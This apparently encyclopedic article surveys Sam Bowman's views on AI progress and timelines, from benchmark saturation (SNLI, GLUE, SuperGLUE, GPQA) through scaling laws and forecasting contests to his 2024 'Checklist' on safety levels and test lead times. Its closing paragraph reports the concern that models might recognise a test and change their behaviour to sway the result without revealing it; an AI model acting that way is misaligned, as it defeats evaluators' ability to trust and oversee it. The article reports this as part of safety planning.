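# Sam Bowman's views on AI timelines and the pace of AI progress

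## Bowman's work and how quickly its benchmarks were solved

Samuel R. Bowman works on technical AI safety at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Bowman started at Stanford mainly as a phonologist, switched to neural networks, and completed a PhD there in 2016 under Chris Potts and Chris Manning. Bowman went straight from the PhD to a faculty post at New York University (NYU), and says the position is now on hold for a long-term leave. From 2022 to 2024 Bowman also led NYU's Alignment Research Group, which worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The British policy writer Sam Bowman is a different person.

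Since 2021 Bowman has written and spoken about AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. A person with short timelines thinks very capable AI is likely within years rather than decades. Bowman had already spent years building tests that researchers used to compare language systems, and had seen those systems reach human scores sooner than the tests' builders expected.

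A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Since about 2018, researchers have mostly built language systems in two stages. They pretrain a model on general text, which gives it a broad command of the language, and then fine-tune it on examples of one task. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. It is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. The time this takes is a rough gauge of the pace of progress, though it also depends on how hard and how well made the benchmark is.

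### From SNLI to GPQA

Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, discussed the origins of this work with Bowman. As a student, Bowman wanted to find out whether neural networks could learn the meaning of sentences, but there was too little data to tell. One excellent expert-written dataset had about a hundred examples. Another had about 5,000, and its creators ran a competition to encourage the use of neural networks, but as Bowman remembered it, none of the top ten or so entries used one.

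Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, therefore introduced a set a hundred times larger, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a system must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. About 2,500 online workers wrote the pairs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and the majority of five votes was taken as the correct answer. Individual workers matched that answer 89.0% of the time. The best model, a conventional statistical classifier, scored 78.2%, and the best neural network scored 77.6%. Every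 model tested wrongly labelled "A man bit a dog" as following from a caption in which a German shepherd bites a man.

Within two years a neural network had reached 86.7% on SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman judged that SNLI left too little room to compare strong models, and released a successor, MultiNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its 433,000 sentence pairs come from ten genres of English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. Only five of the ten appear in the training data, so a system that had only picked up the quirks of its training texts should do worse on the other five. The best model scored about 72% overall, well below its SNLI score, but it did almost equally well on familiar and unfamiliar genres (72.3% and 72.1%). Bowman told Potts that this was the project's big surprise and that the reason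 was still unclear.

To avoid relying on any one task, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), with Bowman as senior author, combined nine existing tasks, including MultiNLI, into one average score in *GLUE*. Their best system scored 70.0, and they concluded that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". Six months later, Google's pretrained model BERT scored 80.5 (*BERT*, 2018). By late May 2019 the top score was 83.9. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, were then the first to measure human performance on the full set. They hired non-experts, who scored 87.1 after brief instructions and 20 examples per task. In early July, about six weeks later and less than fifteen months after GLUE's release, a model scored 88.4, according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) in *SuperGLUE*.

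SuperGLUE, GLUE's replacement, kept its two hardest tasks and added six more, which the team picked from about 30 proposals. People averaged 89.8, and the best baseline averaged 71.5. The team wrote that it expected the gaps to be "challenging to close". On 29 December 2020, about twenty months after the benchmark appeared, a Microsoft model closed the average gap with a score of 89.9. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper on that model, attributes the improvement to scaling it up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

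*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average does not mean a higher score on every task. A combination of several DeBERTa models reached an average of 90.3 in January 2021 but beat people on only three of the eight tasks, all of which involved questions about a passage of text. It trailed people by at most about four points on the other five.

By November 2023, when Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, released GPQA, a benchmark had to require specialist knowledge to be hard. SuperGLUE had deliberately excluded such knowledge four years earlier. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how people and GPT-4 scored. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending more than half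 an hour per question with full use of the web, compared with 25% for guessing. People with or working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions on which the experts later recognised a mistake. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 39%.

| Benchmark | Released | Human score | Best model at release | Later progress | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
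| SNLI | August 2015 | 89.0% | 78.2% | 86.7% by April 2017 | No longer a central test; still in research use in 2024 |
| MultiNLI | April 2017 | 88.7% (one person); 92.0% and 92.8% (vote of five) | about 72% | Passed the one-person figure in 2019; 92.2% and 91.9% by December 2021 | No longer a central test; still in research use in 2024 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | 70.0 | Passed humans in early July 2019 | Saturated |
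| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 71.5 | Passed humans on 29 December 2020 | Saturated |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 65% (74% corrected) | 39% | Substantial gains by May 2026 | A standard test for the strongest models in May 2026 |

The human column mixes different kinds of measurement, which on MultiNLI affects when models appear to have passed people. The 88.7% figure is the rate at which individual workers agreed with a majority that included their own vote. Nangia and Bowman instead took the majority vote of five new workers, which gave 92.0% on familiar genres and 92.8% on unfamiliar ones. Several 2019 models beat the 88.7% figure on the development set, the portion of the data that researchers use for tuning. The higher figures took longer to beat. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) lists Google's T5 at 92.2% on familiar genres, slightly above people, and 91.9% on unfamiliar ones,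 still below them.

SNLI and MultiNLI have seen some renewed use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses both to evaluate large language models. When asked in 2023 whether the task was solved, Bowman answered that only someone who was "a bit more of a troll" would say so, but that the main questions about language models were now about other things.

### A long gradual slope

Potts recalled that many colleagues had thought GLUE would be too hard. Bowman had hoped for "a long gradual slope", a benchmark on which both weak and strong systems would have room to improve for some time. In Bowman's view, the design largely worked because many different ideas did raise the score, but "all of that work wound up happening in a pretty short period of time". Bowman was recalling the designers' hopes five years later, which is weaker evidence than a dated forecast from 2018 would be. The published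 papers support this account, most clearly in the case of the one GLUE task that early systems could not do at all.

That task, which GLUE calls WNLI, comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles. A typical item states that Mark told Pete many lies about himself, which Pete put in his book, and adds that "he" should have been more truthful. The grammar doesn't show that "he" is Mark, so the reader has to work it out. GLUE had only 634 training examples for the task, and the puzzles were written to defeat simple statistical cues. No system in the GLUE paper beat the 65.1% scored by always giving the more common answer. Early papers then left the task out. Bowman recalled their excuse as being that the puzzles were "impossible", though *BERT* uses the phrase "the problematic WNLI set".

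People scored 95.9% on it, so the puzzles were sound. In May 2019 Nangia and Bowman described tasks of this kind, with little training data and no easy cues, as a serious blind spot of neural networks. Within weeks, researchers who generated extra training examples had raised the machine score to 90.4%. The SuperGLUE team still expected the remaining gap to be "relatively difficult to close" and put a reworked version of the puzzles into the new benchmark. On that version, people scored 100% and BERT scored 64.3%, again slightly less than a system would get by always giving the same answer. By January 2021 DeBERTa had scored 95.9%.

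The researchers who knew these tests best, including Bowman, underestimated the systems more than once in three years. Scores that stayed at chance level did not indicate how soon a test would be solved.

### Why a high score may not show ability

These results do not establish that the systems understood language as people do, and Bowman was among those who argued this. A few months after DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that evaluation for many language tasks had broken down. They wrote that systems at the top of the leaderboards could still fail dramatically on simple examples of the skill being tested, and had not reached human-level competence.

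They distinguish a task, the skill that researchers care about, from a benchmark, the dataset used to measure it. A system that lacks the skill can still do well on the dataset if the data contains artifacts, which are accidental patterns that give away the answer. Datasets written by crowdworkers, including SNLI, tend to be full of easy, repetitive cases.

Ambiguous examples inflate scores in a subtler way. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" doesn't imply that Ed ate a sandwich, for instance, but some regulators have said it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. On these examples, a person gives their own reading, while a model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels can predict which reading the majority will choose. The model can then outscore any single person without being a better reader.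 Earlier results from Nangia and Bowman fit this account. On a GLUE task that involves judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT beat the human workers by more than 12 points on one measure. BERT had trained on 364,000 examples, while the workers had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman counted only the items on which all five workers agreed, the overall human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

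A nearly saturated benchmark is also poor at measuring further progress because it has too little statistical power, the ability of a test to detect a real difference. Going from 80% to 81% correct removes a twentieth of the errors, as does going from 98% to 98.1%, but a benchmark needs about a hundred times as many questions to detect the second improvement reliably.

Bowman and Dahl ask for benchmarks that test the whole skill, have reliable labels and enough statistical power, and do not reward socially biased systems. They reject the popular shortcut of collecting only examples that some existing model gets wrong. This guarantees low scores for a while, but it can leave out whole areas of the skill that the existing model already handles, and it favours new models that make different mistakes over models that make fewer.

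The human scores in the comparison are also unreliable. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that SuperGLUE's human scores come from several separate efforts, and that some are based on only 100 test items per task. With 100 items, one changed answer moves the task score by one point and the eight-task average by about 0.125, which is more than the 0.1-point margin by which DeBERTa first beat the human average.

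These objections mostly concern what it means for a system to pass the human baseline, and they do less to explain how quickly scores rose. Scores on the same flawed benchmark, SuperGLUE, went from 71.5 in 2019 to 89.9 at the end of 2020. Better use of artifacts could account for some of that rise, but scores also improved on test sets that researchers had built to expose systems' weaknesses. Bowman took up that evidence next.

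### The dangers of underclaiming

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language systems, had grown wary of industry hype. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that many had overcorrected and were describing AI systems as less capable than they are, which Bowman called underclaiming.

The most common form is to treat the failures of old models as limits of current ones. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that automatically adding text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, could fool the best systems without fooling people. The strongest system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39. XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 89 on the ordinary version and 69 on the same altered version, so the error rate on the altered version had fallen by about half in two years. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning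 in general, often without mentioning which model had failed.

Publication delays make the problem worse. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a major 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, and a similar check on a conference later that year gave a lag of two years, but either lag is long for this field. Someone surveying the literature will therefore see the successes of new systems alongside the weaknesses of old ones, and may come to doubt the successes. Bowman's example is the Winograd task from SuperGLUE. BERT does slightly worse than chance on it and DeBERTa reaches 96%, although their designs are so similar that most analysis methods for one would run on the other unchanged.

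Bowman also criticizes how some authors cite a philosophical argument by Bender and Koller, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, as if it were a finding about how well models perform. He accepts the argument under some definitions of "meaning" but notes that it yields no predictions about tasks that take place wholly in language. Another of his criticisms is that some authors quote low scores on test sets that consist entirely of a model's own errors. Any model that ever makes a mistake would score zero on such a set, and in principle a careful person could too.

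Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. In the paper, he also calls for better forecasting, including work on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computing power.

Bowman argued that understating progress in AI can lead companies to ignore researchers' accurate warnings about bias, because a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it understands nothing. He expected language technology to keep improving "over the coming decades", if only because cheaper computing would allow larger models, and expected upheavals in education, medicine and law. Governments and researchers can hardly prepare for such changes if the field's own papers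 understate its progress. Bowman also discussed the worry that highly capable AI could be catastrophic for humanity. He called none of the arguments for it conclusive, but held that even a small risk of catastrophe would call for a dramatic response.

This passage contains the paper's only statement about when such AI might arrive: "Expert forecasts suggest that this could take place within a few decades". The forecasts come from a 2018 survey of experts by Grace and colleagues, not from Bowman. His own wording about further progress is even vaguer ("over many years or decades"), and he gives no probability for any date.

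In the 2023 interview with Bowman, Potts objected that modest claims about AI protect people who have heard only the hype. Members of the public write to Potts with alarming plans, such as scoring job applications with a model trained on film reviews, and Potts expected to hear soon from a lawyer who wanted ChatGPT to help with contracts. Potts argued that answering them with a flat "no way" might prevent real harm, even if it undersells what some system could do.

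Bowman agreed that the hype was real and that screening job applicants with such a model was a terrible idea, but replied that the paper was much more about how researchers talk to one another than about what they tell the press. Arguing against the screening plan did not require understating anything, because rigorous evidence could show that it would go wrong "in these 10 ways". Bowman was more afraid that the field would split between people convinced that models work and people convinced that they don't, and that capable academics would lose their influence over the companies that build the systems.

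The reply is persuasive for the film-review model, where the evidence is plain. It is weaker for the lawyer, who cannot easily see where a contract analysis has gone wrong and may need an answer before anyone has run the tests. Potts and Bowman had already run into this difficulty when they argued over whether language models can handle negation. The models did well when Bowman gave them short, natural stories to continue and badly when Potts set them explicit reasoning problems, so both had described the same systems correctly.

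## 2022 and 2023: the first estimates and the case from scaling

In the underclaiming paper of 2021, Bowman relied on other people's surveys for dates. On 8 April 2022, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, he compared his expectations with a specific probability and date. Google had published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, that week. In *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), an alarmed user gave a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. The user withdrew the call for an alarm two days later but stood by the probabilities for roughly human-level AI.

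Another user objected that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, had barely moved. Bowman replied that people who already forecast the field might have expected some of this progress. He added that the linked forecast was early anyway, giving more than a 10% chance before spring 2025. He called that "extraordinarily aggressive" by the standards of conventional wisdom and "probably a little more aggressive than I'd be". Bowman did not give his own figure, but his wording suggests it was not far from 10%.

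The forecast was almost certainly the one on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). This fits another reply in the thread, which mentioned a stricter version of the question with dates about a decade later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a single "weakly general" system had to meet several requirements, including passing a form of Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person), scoring well on the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and playing video games. A system could meet this modest standard without matching people in everything, so Bowman's comment was not an estimate for AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.

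The difference in definition also explains part of the gap from conventional wisdom. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers published that August, put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2059, but that is a much more demanding milestone.

The Metaculus forecast was also unstable. Its median moved from 2043 to 2039 within about a week and reached 2033 by 18 April, though Astral Codex Ten noted that it had also been 2033 in 2020. One commenter in the LessWrong thread compared the forecast to a poll, because nobody bets on the answer and forecasters with good records get no extra weight. In July 2025 the question was still open, with a median of May 2027. The event had therefore not happened by spring 2025, but this doesn't show whether Bowman's slightly more cautious view was better, because someone who gives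 an event a 10% chance also expects it not to happen.

### "Another decade or so"

Later in 2022, Bowman launched the NYU Alignment Research Group with an essay urging language researchers to take AI safety seriously. In it, he made two claims about timing, with different dates and levels of confidence.

The first claim is that it "seems plausible" that "another decade or so of progress at this rate" could produce human-like behaviour in most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. A decade or so from 2022 is the early 2030s. Bowman expected the progress to come from new scientific ideas as well as larger models.

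The second claim is more confident but allows much more time: if deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, can reach this level at all, "we'll almost certainly see it within the next few decades". Bowman did not say how likely deep learning is to reach this level. Someone who gave it a 60% chance, and took "almost certainly" to mean 95%, would arrive at 57%. Someone who thought deep learning could never reach this level could also accept the claim, because it is conditional.

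Both claims leave out robotics, and neither requires systems to think as people do. Bowman held that human-like behaviour on some key aspects of language, reasoning and planning would be enough to have extreme consequences. A system that could write a plan, carry it out and revise it along the way could take on professional work. Bowman expected people to start setting systems up this way once the systems reached that level, and gave the example of a model that builds a whole app from a specification.

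To support the second claim, Bowman wrote that some experiments already came within "a couple orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) of the computation that a human brain does in a lifetime. The essay gives no figures, but a common middle estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations.

The computation used to train a language model is roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. PaLM trained on about 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, however, and the result varies with them:

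| Assumed brain speed (operations a second) | Total over 30 years | GPT-3's training, by comparison | PaLM's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | about 10²² | about 30 times as much | about 250 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁴ | about a third | about 2.5 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | about 10²⁶ | about 1/300 | about 1/40 |

Bowman's loose wording is appropriate given this uncertainty. The comparison weakens one reason to expect a long wait, that computers might be millions of times too weak, but it can't show that a given amount of computation is enough. By the middle estimate, PaLM had already used more than a human lifetime's worth of computation, yet it did not reason or plan like an adult. A person also starts with a brain shaped by evolution and learns from far less text. Even if the estimated amount of computation is right, researchers may lack a method that uses it as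 well as a brain does.

Many of Bowman's colleagues doubted that existing methods could solve all the important problems in their field. In spring 2022, Bowman and other researchers, led by Julian Michael, surveyed people who publish on language technology. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed that solving some important real-world problems in the field would require strong structure designed by experts, such as built-in grammar or symbolic reasoning. If they are right, enlarging existing models will not solve those problems, although combining deep learning with such structure might.

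Despite doubts about the method, about 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. *Survey of NLP Researchers* reports that 87% expected continued research in the field to do good overall, and that about a third of this group also considered a global catastrophe plausible. However, respondents may have read "plausible" as anything from a real danger to a bare possibility.

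### What scaling laws predict

The phrase "progress at this rate" assumes that the rate will continue. Bowman (2023) sets out the case for expecting this in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a survey for policymakers, advocates and scholars outside the field. It presents views that Bowman believed were fairly widely shared among the people building the models, most of them in private laboratories. The first point is that models get predictably more capable with more investment, even without new ideas, and the second is that many important abilities appear unpredictably.

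The predictable part is a model's loss, its average error in guessing the next token of text that it has not seen. In its simplest form, the scaling law for loss is a smooth curve:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where C is the computation used in training and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The constants a and b, which researchers fit to measurements, set how far above the floor the curve starts and how quickly it falls.

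Suppose a laboratory trains three small models, using 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.79 and 2.63. These losses fit a curve with L∞ = 2, a = 1 and b = 0.1, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor of 2. Before paying for a run with 1,000 units, the laboratory can predict that it will reach a loss of 2.50. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the drop from 3.00 to 2.50 means the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from about 5% to about 8%.

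OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by fitting a trend to small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources, and the trend accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. Bowman considered such precision unusual in the history of software. He saw it as a strong driver of investment, because a team can ask for many millions of dollars for a training run and be reasonably confident that the result will be valuable. In slides from the same year, *A few technical points to keep in mind*, Bowman (2023) described this as a reliable way to turn spending on computing into commercially valuable advances, and dated its arrival to around 2019–2020.

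The series from OpenAI's first GPT model to GPT-3 is the strongest example of what the recipe can do. The first model could label short texts but generally could not write coherently. GPT-2 wrote reasonably well and could follow some simple instructions. GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks. The three models have nearly the same design, but training GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computation as training the first. Almost all the innovations between them were in running very large computing jobs. This supports Bowman's view that progress could continue without a new theory of language, provided that someone keeps paying for larger runs.

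### What they leave out

The same curve is little help in predicting what a new model will be able to do. A rise from 5% to 8% in the probability of the correct next token doesn't show whether the model can add large numbers or write a working program. Bowman compared a laboratory that trains a larger model to someone "buying a mystery box". The laboratory can be confident that it will get valuable new abilities, but it can't say which ones, or how it would need to prepare to release them responsibly.

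GPT-3 had two such surprises. One was few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a handful of examples in a single conversation. GPT-3's developers seem to have discovered how well this worked on practical tasks only after training the model. The other was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model does better on hard problems by writing out its steps. Researchers discovered this several months after GPT-3 came into wide use.

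Individual test scores can be just as hard to extrapolate. A model may consistently fail a task that another model, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. Larger models did better overall on BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks, but scores on a single task might rise gradually, jump, stay flat, fall or fluctuate.

Bowman had given Potts a calmer account two months earlier, saying that most published curves rose smoothly, with an occasional dramatic jump. He had helped with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers gave several third prizes, but no entry revealed an exception large and important enough to win first prize. The two accounts are compatible. Scale usually helps, which supports a forecast of general improvement, but nobody can rely on it to help with a particular task by a particular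 date.

Schaeffer and colleagues, also in 2023, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. For example, a test might count a five-digit answer to a sum as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the model seems to go from almost useless to fairly good even though its skill improved at an even pace. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, much of the apparent jump became a smooth rise.

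This undermines the idea that abilities appear suddenly, and suggests that a finer measure could give early warning of some of them. It does less to solve the laboratory's problem, because a customer who needs a correct invoice gets little from four correct digits out of five. The point at which the whole answer becomes reliable still matters. Partial credit also helps only with tasks that someone has thought to test, and nobody was measuring progress on chain-of-thought reasoning before it was discovered.

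Later evidence also supports caution about predicting performance on single tasks. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. A scaling law for loss is therefore a good reason to expect the next, larger model to be better, but it can't be used to set a date for human-level reasoning, because no one knows what loss that would require, or whether any loss would be low enough.

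### When forecasters expected too little

Because the curves could not be used to predict dates, Bowman looked at past forecasts. He wrote that experts had often predicted less progress with language models than occurred, but he knew of no precise evaluation of their mostly informal forecasts. The clearest evidence came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, reported on in 2022.

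The contest opened in summer 2021. Experienced professional forecasters had access to experts and extensive evidence, and could win money for accuracy. They predicted the best score that language models would reach on two tests in each of the next four years. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from school history to professional law.

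The consensus forecast for mid-2022 was about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the best systems scored about 50% and 67.5%. By Bowman's account, the results after one year were well above what the forecasters had thought possible by 2024. In early 2023, GPT-4 passed their 2025 forecast on the only test for which OpenAI had reported a comparable result.

Bowman concluded from this that it was "worth planning for the possibility" of continued fast progress. The evidence is enough to justify taking fast progress seriously, but it would not support a much stronger conclusion. Two tests are a small sample, and the same advances in language models raised both scores, so the two errors are not independent. High scores on fixed tests can also overstate what a system can do elsewhere, as Bowman had argued in 2021. Still, the contest shows that good forecasters with money at stake could expect advances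 years later than they came, which makes a confident prediction of slow progress hard to defend.

Bowman had already applied this reasoning to choosing research topics. In the February 2023 interview with Potts, he said the new NYU group would look for questions that would stay relevant and avoid those tied to "contingent limitations of current models that are predictably going to go away". A larger model may solve a puzzle before a researcher finishes a three-year study of why an earlier model fails at it.

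It is hard to know which limitations will go away, since scaling laws don't predict individual skills. One answer is to choose problems that remain, or get worse, as models improve. The group's plans included experiments in which people have to solve a task reliably with help from an AI system that has knowledge they lack but can't be fully trusted. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but people using it would still need a way to tell when it was wrong.

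## 2024: planning for human-level AI within the decade

In 2023 Bowman wanted safety researchers to pick problems that better models would not solve for them. By September 2024 he was leading a technical safety group at Anthropic and had begun to work out when each problem would need to be solved. He published the result on 3 September as *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. The essay is mostly a list of tasks, and their order and urgency depend on a few assumptions about how fast AI will improve.

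### What Bowman assumed about pace

The milestone in the essay is transformative AI (TAI), which Bowman defines roughly as AI that could be a drop-in replacement for humans in every job that people can do remotely, including AI research and development. He uses the term interchangeably with "broadly human-level AI". He notes that some people use AGI in the same sense, but avoids the word because it is "overloaded" and others reserve it for broadly superhuman systems. The distinction matters for dates, since a forecast of superhuman AI by 2030 would be much bolder than a forecast of TAI by 2030. (He did use the word the following year, in an essay on "early AGI systems" for Anthropic's research blog.)

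Bowman assumes that TAI is possible and "will probably be developed this decade", which ordinarily means by the end of 2029, a little over five years after he wrote. That is a few years earlier than the "another decade or so" in his 2022 essay, even though TAI is a more demanding milestone, requiring AI good enough to replace people in every remote job. He also expects TAI to arrive in a business, policy and cultural setting "not wildly different from today", so a planner who accepts his view can't count on new institutions or a calmer market to make the work easier.

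Bowman wrote that none of these assumptions was a certainty, but that all were "plausible enough to be worth taking seriously when making plans". The essay drew heavily on discussions with colleagues, and he had permission to share it, but he stressed that it did not commit Anthropic to anything and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points.

This hedge makes it hard to tell how likely Bowman thinks TAI is this decade. "Probably" suggests a chance above 50%, but Bowman calls the whole statement, including the "probably", only plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised this problem in comments on the LessWrong copy of the essay. Greenblatt was confused by what seemed to be "probabilities of probabilities", took Bowman to mean better than even odds of TAI before 2030, and thought this a bit too high. Greenblatt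 put the chance that TAI is possible at 98% and the chance that it arrives before 2030 at "maybe 35%".

The gap between the two matters less for planning than for a bet, because a company that sees a one-in-three chance of something dangerous within about five years has nearly as much reason to prepare as one that sees an even chance. Greenblatt wanted some preparations to happen sooner than Bowman did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rests on a similar assumption. It treats timing as highly uncertain but calls powerful AI by 2030 "plausible", and so favours safety measures that developers could put in place quickly.

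Bowman also expected that AI could exceed human level in most of the abilities that matter, and thought TAI could speed up AI research dramatically, potentially leading to substantially superhuman systems "within just a few months or years". The speed-up follows fairly directly from his definition, since AI that can do every remote job can do the work of an AI researcher, and a company could run many copies of it. How far the speed-up would go is much less certain. If TAI arrived at the end of 2027, Bowman's range would put superhuman systems anywhere from spring 2028 to the early 2030s. Greenblatt thought going from TAI to superhuman systems might take a few years, or much longer if researchers ran out of better algorithms. He gave perhaps a 40% chance that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically even if TAI came soon.

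### A middle stage that could end abruptly

Bowman divides the future into three stages and matches them to the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assigns higher levels to models that could do more damage and requires stronger protections for them.

| Stage | The best models | Safety level | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before TAI | Cannot yet replace people in all remote jobs | ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps early ASL-4 | Most of the work |
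| Early TAI | Starting to qualify as TAI, but not dramatically superhuman in most fields | ASL-4 | Learning to align superhuman systems, with help from AI researchers |
| Broadly superhuman AI | Can take enormously consequential actions that people struggle to understand | ASL-5 | Ideally none left |

In September 2024, Bowman said the world was in the first stage and added, "Things are likely more urgent than they appear." He took the list of tasks more seriously than the stages, because the stages rely on the assumption that danger rises with ability, which is not guaranteed.

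He expected early TAI to arrive "gradually and somewhat ambiguously". For example, a system might match professional programmers well before it could manage a company's accounts, so no single day would mark when it could replace every remote worker. But he also warned that this stage could end abruptly if AI-assisted research set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance brings the next one sooner.

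The same process can look slow at first and then sudden. For example, if AI ability doubles in twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three, and the fourth takes six weeks. Ability would double once in the first year and at least five times in the second. If each doubling instead took longer than the last, because the easy discoveries had run out, there would be no explosion.

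In this example, nothing special happens when progress starts to look explosive. Greenblatt similarly argued, in response to the essay, that "intelligence-explosion level" is not a meaningful threshold, because if research has already sped up and will keep speeding up, the explosion is already happening. Greenblatt also found the middle stage hard to reconcile with Bowman's definition of TAI. AI that could replace every AI researcher should make research more than ten times faster, perhaps thirty times, but Bowman describes a period in which AI speeds research up "very significantly" without causing an explosion. If Greenblatt is right, much of the acceleration could come before anyone agrees that TAI has arrived, and the middle stage could be shorter than the plan suggests.

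### Why the work has to start early

Bowman based his deadlines on this forecast. He did not think alignment had to be perfect for early TAI, because developers would not yet trust the systems with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it grew into a global catastrophe. By the end of the middle stage, they would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" the core of the alignment problem, or an almost equally difficult problem whose solution would rule out a catastrophic loss of control. He listed no tasks for the third stage. By then, so much would be happening so fast that a developer would be unlikely to recover from a major error, and AI systems would be better than people at any remaining research.

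The tests that show which stage a developer has reached have to come earlier still. Bowman wanted strong tests for ASL-4 to exist by the time models reached ASL-3, and those for ASL-5 by the time they reached ASL-4. AI improves quickly, a good test takes many attempts to get right, and the precautions a test triggers can take a long time to put in place. He admitted that such early tests would "seem premature and divorced from current practice".

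Suppose a new test takes a year to build, and the ability it measures doubles every four months. The ability will double three times in that year, so the team has to start when models are at an eighth of the dangerous level. In general, if the test takes L months to build and ability doubles every d months, work has to begin when ability is 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level. If the precautions take another six months to install after the test is ready, and have to be in place by the time models become dangerous, work has to begin at about 1/23 of that level.

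Faster progress also uses up the safety margin between tests sooner. Anthropic's policy at the time called for tests that gave a warning some way before a model became dangerous, so that the company would not train a model under moderate security and only later find that it had needed more. After a model passed, developers could do some more research and scaling before testing again. The table shows how long a fourfold margin would last and the starting point for a test that takes a year to build.

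| Ability doubles every | Ability when work must start, as a share of the dangerous level | How long a fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/4 | 12 months |
| 4 months | 1/8 | 8 months |
| 2 months | 1/64 | 4 months |
| 1 month | 1/4,096 | 2 months |

A change of pace during the year is harder to plan for. A team that expects four-month doublings starts work when models are at an eighth of the dangerous level. If AI then speeds up research and the doubling time falls to two months halfway through the year, models reach the dangerous level after nine months, three months before the test is ready.

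Bowman therefore expected the margins to become "unsustainable" in the middle stage. Developers would have to assess every nontrivial advance they knew of, whether it came from their own laboratory, published research or something a user had done with a model. Many would require new tests, which would have to be fast and largely automatic. Models might also recognise a test and change their behaviour to influence the result, without writing down any reasoning that would reveal this.

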